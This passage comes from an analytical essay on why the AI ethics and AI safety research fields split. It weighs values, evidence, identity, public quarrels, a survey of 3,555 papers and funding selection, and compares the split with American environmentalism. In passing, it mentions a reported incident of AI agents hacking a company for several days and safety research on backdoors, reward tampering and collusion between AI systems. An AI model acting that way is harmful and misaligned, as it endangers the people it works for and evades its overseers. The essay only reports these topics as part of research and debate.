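Bristow and colleagues write that safety research mainly expresses utilitarian values and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They describe ethics research as egalitarian or prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

The difference between utilitarians and prioritarians explains less of the split than one might expect. Suppose a grant could either stop 20,000 poor families from wrongly losing their housing benefit or reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk would save 8,000 lives on average. A utilitarian would probably choose the risk reduction. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worst off, might well choose it too, because extinction would also kill the world's poor, and dying is worse than losing a housing benefit.

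Someone who prefers the families needs a further reason. They might distrust any estimate as small as one in a million, or think that a government owes something special to people it has wronged. Both views are respectable, and the second is close to what many AI ethics researchers mean by justice.

If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, these refinements would hardly matter, because almost every moral theory supports trying to prevent that. Moral outlook therefore matters most among people who think the risk is small or distant. So beliefs about the risk explain much of what critics of longtermism attribute to values.

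Another moral difference concerns blame. In the stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe, ethics researchers think developers have a real choice about what they build and should answer for it. Safety researchers see companies and countries as caught in a race that nobody can easily leave. Someone who thinks developers have a choice will think a safety researcher at an AI company is helping to cause the problem, while someone who sees a race may think the same person is doing the most useful job in the world.

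If values kept the fields apart, people in AI ethics and AI safety who agreed on the chance of catastrophe would still disagree about where the next million dollars should go, even if none of them could receive any of it. It would be easy to survey members of both fields on the chance of catastrophe and where the money should go, but no such survey seems to have been published.

### What counts as evidence

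Fairness researchers can usually point to people an AI system has already harmed. Safety researchers concerned with human extinction have no past cases to study, so they have relied more on arguments, forecasts and experiments in which they try to make a model misbehave.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, explain why disagreements about preventing human extinction are so hard to settle. Extinction happens at most once and leaves nobody to learn from it. If it doesn't happen, nobody can tell which grants helped to prevent it. Environmentalists, by contrast, can measure carbon dioxide, water quality and the number of species in a forest.

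The kind of harm being studied also affects the choice of method. In the conference survey, respondents' preference for studying people was 0.33 points weaker for future harms than for current ones, after allowing for discipline. Some researchers were also prejudiced about methods. A technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale couldn't see how much they could learn from ten people.

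If the two fields are divided over evidence, their quarrel should ease as more dangerous behaviour by AI systems is documented in real incidents, whoever funds the research. An incident in which agents hack a company for several days is much closer than a thought experiment to the kind of evidence AI ethics researchers accept. It may be too soon to tell whether such incidents have changed many minds.

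But evidence costs money. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another planned a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, but gave it up after losing a major grant. A donor who paid for such studies could change which evidence exists, so even this difference between the fields depends partly on funding.

### Political and social identity

Ethics researchers often describe the safety community as a group of highly educated white men from elite universities who, because of their background, don't see the needs of other people. Bristow and colleagues report this complaint, along with the reply that critics attack safety researchers' motives to avoid answering their arguments. Many prominent people in AI ethics are on the political left and see technology as part of a struggle between the powerful and the marginalised. The safety community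 has more libertarians and more people who prefer not to discuss politics.

There seems to be no good survey of the two fields' politics, so this rests on impressions. There are also many exceptions. Bristow and colleagues point out that both the left and the right include people who take runaway AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

Identity can also affect which methods researchers use. A theoretical researcher told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies of people because her colleagues would see them as "'woman' research" and think less of her. She had no objection to the method, and nobody was paying her to avoid it. If enough researchers choose this way, two fields can separate even though their members would privately agree about most things.

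If identity is a large part of the cause, people will quarrel even when they want the same policy. Some of the best-known quarrels in AI fit this prediction well.

### How the quarrels hardened the groups

Most of the differences above already existed by 2018, when both fields were small and their researchers could still meet at the same conference. People became much angrier after that.

The first big fight was with Google. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their biases and energy use. Google asked her not to publish it and then, according to Campos and Schiff, pushed her to resign. Gebru says Google fired her. No effective-altruist donor was involved in the dispute, but it became a test of loyalty, and ethics researchers remembered who had spoken up.

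Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 got front-page coverage. Some prominent ethics researchers criticised him because he had not taken a similar stand for Gebru. Bristow and colleagues list related grievances, such as safety advocates describing ethics researchers' concerns as less "existentially serious" and gloating about their press coverage. On the other side, they list ethics researchers calling fear of AI a fetish, a religion or a marketing campaign.

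The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 made things worse. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The letter cited a paper by Gebru and her co-authors as evidence of the danger, but they criticized the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that hype and fear about imaginary future minds overshadowed these. They wanted rules for the companies that were already causing harm.

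Campos and Schiff find the dispute over the letter odd, because Gebru's institute had set out to launch a "Slow AI" movement only the year before. Both sides wanted companies to slow down but fought anyway, as one would expect if identity mattered. But the ethics researchers also had a substantive objection: they thought a letter about superhuman machines would make the companies' products look more impressive and draw regulators' attention to the wrong problems.

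Money doesn't explain these two quarrels very well. One began with a dispute between an employee and Google, and the other with a letter from an institute that had its own donors. Money explains more of the anger in late 2022, when Gebru's *Wired* essay followed the collapse of FTX.

By then even newcomers could see the hostility. Häggström recalls a talk that November by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just gone to work on safety at OpenAI. Months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

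Hinton told a reporter that AI much smarter than people was the graver danger, but that the discrimination AI already causes also had to be "confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of leaving out the second point when they quoted Hinton in their paper on TESCREAL. Without it, Hinton sounds as if he didn't care about discrimination.

Even so, the sides in an argument don't always match the two camps. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued that AI posed no existential threat. Her debate partner was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wanted AI development to go faster.

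### How often the papers fight

Research papers contain fewer of these arguments than social media might suggest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 ethics and safety papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety has no such conference, so they took 1,780 papers from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

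They had a language model read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. One was for how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions, or with the tension between the fields. The other was for how far it combines their ideas. They treated anything below 3 as low. They couldn't get the full text of 19 papers, and of the remaining 3,536, 95.4% scored low on both. They call this "disengagement". The other 163 papers look like this:

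| Treatment of the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation: serious engagement, no attempt to combine ideas | 26 | 6 |
| Coexistence: ideas from both fields, little discussion of the disagreement | 24 | 48 |
| Bridging: both | 21 | 38 |

Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, openly reject the other side's outlook. Ethics papers are about four times as likely to do so as safety papers.

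The term "disengagement" makes the separation sound worse than it is. About a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field, but most of these still count as disengaged because the mention is only in passing. A paper on how image classifiers fail in fog has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. Most cardiology papers presumably ignore oncology too, and people don't attribute that to funding.

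The sampling may also distort the results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer area that tries to bring social science into safety research and where one would expect to find links between the two fields. They also labelled papers by venue, so a safety paper that appeared at AIES counts as ethics.

The model's scores are reasonable but rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's (Cohen's κ was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They then read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. This raised κ to 0.68 and 0.62, but some of the increase came from the explanations influencing their judgment.

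AI ethics and AI safety share more subjects than their reputations suggest. Researchers in both fields worry about AI systems that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and secrecy about training data. But they often study the same subject for different purposes. For example, ethics researchers want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use, while safety researchers want to know what is going on inside the network so that they can monitor and control it.

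Other subjects appear almost entirely in one side's papers. The ethics papers cover racial disparity, facial recognition and the right to appeal a decision, while the safety papers cover hidden backdoors, tampering with reward signals, collusion between AI systems and what the world might be like after AGI.

Papers that engage seriously with the other field are more likely to discuss values. About 30% of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. No bridging or confrontational paper deals with making models robust against attack, which is the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. Researchers in the two fields argue with each other about whose values AI should serve, but not about engineering. This fits a disagreement about values better than a quarrel over grants, since robustness research needs grants too. But papers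 are weak evidence about quarrels over grants, which researchers usually have in private or on social media.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that they did not analyse funding. They write that private money, lobbying and geopolitics "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". They also list as an open question whether the fields' different disciplinary backgrounds cause some of the tension. Their annotated data are public, so somebody could add the funding statements from the 163 papers and check whether authors with EA-linked grants treat AI ethics differently, which would probably take a few weeks.

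### Häggström's psychological explanation

Häggström offers three guesses about why so many AI ethicists dismiss existential risk, and calls them the most speculative part of his essay.

He thinks some ethicists have talked themselves into dismissing the danger. Many begin their lectures with a joke about the *Terminator* films to show that they are sensible, and after enough repetitions they may come to believe that the subject is silly. He also thinks that people who see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. In his view, they accept weak arguments against the danger to relieve their discomfort.

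The obvious objection is that he assumes his own side is right. He first argues that the risk is real and that the ethicists' counterarguments fail, and only then turns to psychology to explain their opinion. If their arguments are better than he allows, their opinion needs no psychological explanation. His "typical example" of a weak argument comes from a debate in which he was one of the two speakers.

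A critic could also argue that safety researchers might believe in the danger because it makes their work seem heroic, because their friends believe in it, or because their income depends on it. None of these reasons would show that the researchers are wrong.

The case for taking AI risk seriously has become much stronger since Häggström wrote in June 2024. But even if he was right about the risk, his psychological explanation for why others doubt it doesn't follow. People often disbelieve true things for mundane reasons, and Field's survey suggests one such reason, that many experts had barely come across the arguments.

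Häggström's remaining guess is about his own side, and it is the most useful because it doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Safety advocates, including Häggström, used to talk a lot about the trillions of people who might live in the distant future. He now thinks this made the danger sound remote, when he could simply have said that AI might kill his listeners and their families within years. If he is right, some of the distance between the fields came from an unpersuasive argument that effective altruism supplied along with the money.

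### Whether the culture was independent of the money

All these explanations treat culture as separate from funding, which was roughly true at the beginning. According to Campos and Schiff, the safety community had its own beliefs and jargon, and a preference for settling moral questions by calculation, well before Open Philanthropy arrived. It got them from transhumanism, Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and years of argument on mailing lists and LessWrong. Its donors at the time were few and gave comparatively little.

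But once a large donor is choosing whom to pay, culture and money are hard to tell apart. Suppose 80% of researchers with EA-linked grants think that an AI takeover is likely, compared with 30% of similar researchers without grants. It would be tempting to say that the grants changed people's minds. But if 70% of the funded group already thought so before their first grant, then 40 points of the 50-point difference come from the donors' choice of people, and at most 10 come from anything that happened afterwards. (All these numbers are invented. Nobody has collected the real ones.)

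Selection of this kind is likely in a new field. Campos and Schiff point out that early funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence, because AI safety had no degrees or established programmes. Grantmakers in that position will naturally look for applicants who ask the right questions in the right vocabulary, and most of those applicants already belong to the culture. MATS does the same thing more formally when it scores applicants' views on AI risk.

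The people the donors chose already held these opinions, which is a partial defence of the donors. But without a grant, some of them would have taken ordinary software jobs and argued about AI in the evenings. The donors turned a hobby into a profession, which can train students, write reports for senators and antagonise neighbouring fields in a way that a mailing list can't.

The money probably changed the culture too. Around 2015 and 2016, influence in the field moved from Yudkowsky's institute towards a less pessimistic group that included Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. They expected AI to improve gradually and thought experiments on existing systems would help make it safe. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy's grants, about $330 million by 2023, let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

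Effective-altruist money seems to have brought AI safety closer to mainstream machine learning. That should have made it easier for fairness researchers in computer science to talk to safety researchers, though perhaps not for sociologists.

It also brought the field closer to the AI companies, which had the opposite effect. Campos and Schiff compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. They think AI ethics would have been a much more natural ally than the industry, and that the safety community largely failed to form that alliance. Some ties to industry came from friendship and shared beliefs, and others from donors who invested in AI companies or gave them grants. Either kind gave ethics researchers who had watched Google get rid of Gebru good reason to be suspicious.

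AI ethics presumably has a similar loop, in which foundations that care about racial justice fund researchers who share that concern, and those researchers train students who share it too. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that hardly anyone has studied this loop. One-sided research can make the culture of AI safety look like a product of its donors, while that of AI ethics seems to have arisen naturally.

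### The same quarrel among environmentalists

Comparing AI with a movement that divided without a dominant donor can help show whether AI needed one to divide. American environmentalism is a good candidate because it too includes people who mostly fight present harm to particular communities and people who mostly try to protect everyone's future.

In 1982, police arrested hundreds of people in Warren County, North Carolina, for protesting against a toxic waste landfill in a poor and mostly Black area. Five years later, the United Church of Christ reported that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste sites better than income did. Activists built the environmental justice movement around findings like this. In 1990, a group of them wrote to ten of the largest environmental organisations and accused them of having almost no people of colour on their staff and of ignoring the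 communities that pollution hurt most.

Replace "pollution" with "algorithms", and much of that letter could have come from an AI ethics researcher in 2023.

The disagreement later reached climate policy. California passed a climate law in 2006 and decided to use a market in emission permits, which large groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund supported. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so it makes sense to cut it where that is cheapest. But a refinery that buys permits can keep releasing the soot and other pollutants that make its neighbours ill. Environmental justice groups sued the state in 2009 to stop the plan, but eventually lost.

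No single donor dominated American environmentalism the way Open Philanthropy dominated AI safety. The large organisations got money from many foundations, and some had hundreds of thousands of paying members. The movement still divided along lines of race, class, profession and moral priority that look much like those in AI. This is decent evidence that such a division doesn't need a dominant donor.

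The comparison with environmentalism is weaker evidence that money was irrelevant. Environmental justice groups have complained for decades that foundations give most of their money to large national organisations, and a dozen foundations with similar priorities could have much the same effect as one very rich couple. One movement is also a small sample, and choosing it because it resembles AI weakens the evidence further.

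The comparison also suggests how AI is unusual. Environmental justice activists mostly agreed that climate change was real, and many came to see it as their own issue because floods and heat waves hurt poor people most. They could join a climate coalition and argue about permits inside it. AI ethics researchers who think runaway AI is a fantasy have no such reason to join one. Campos and Schiff add that the climate and animal welfare movements presented their causes early on as social problems that ordinary people could do something about, whereas the AI safety movement presented its cause as a technical problem for experts. The AI safety movement therefore had few members who could bring in other concerns or pay for its work if the donors left.

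When California extended its permit market in 2017, legislators paired the extension with a law to monitor and reduce air pollution in the worst-affected neighbourhoods. Many environmental justice groups still opposed the extension, but the air pollution law gave them something they had wanted for years. Biden's 2023 order on AI similarly combined measures on the largest models with measures on people's rights.
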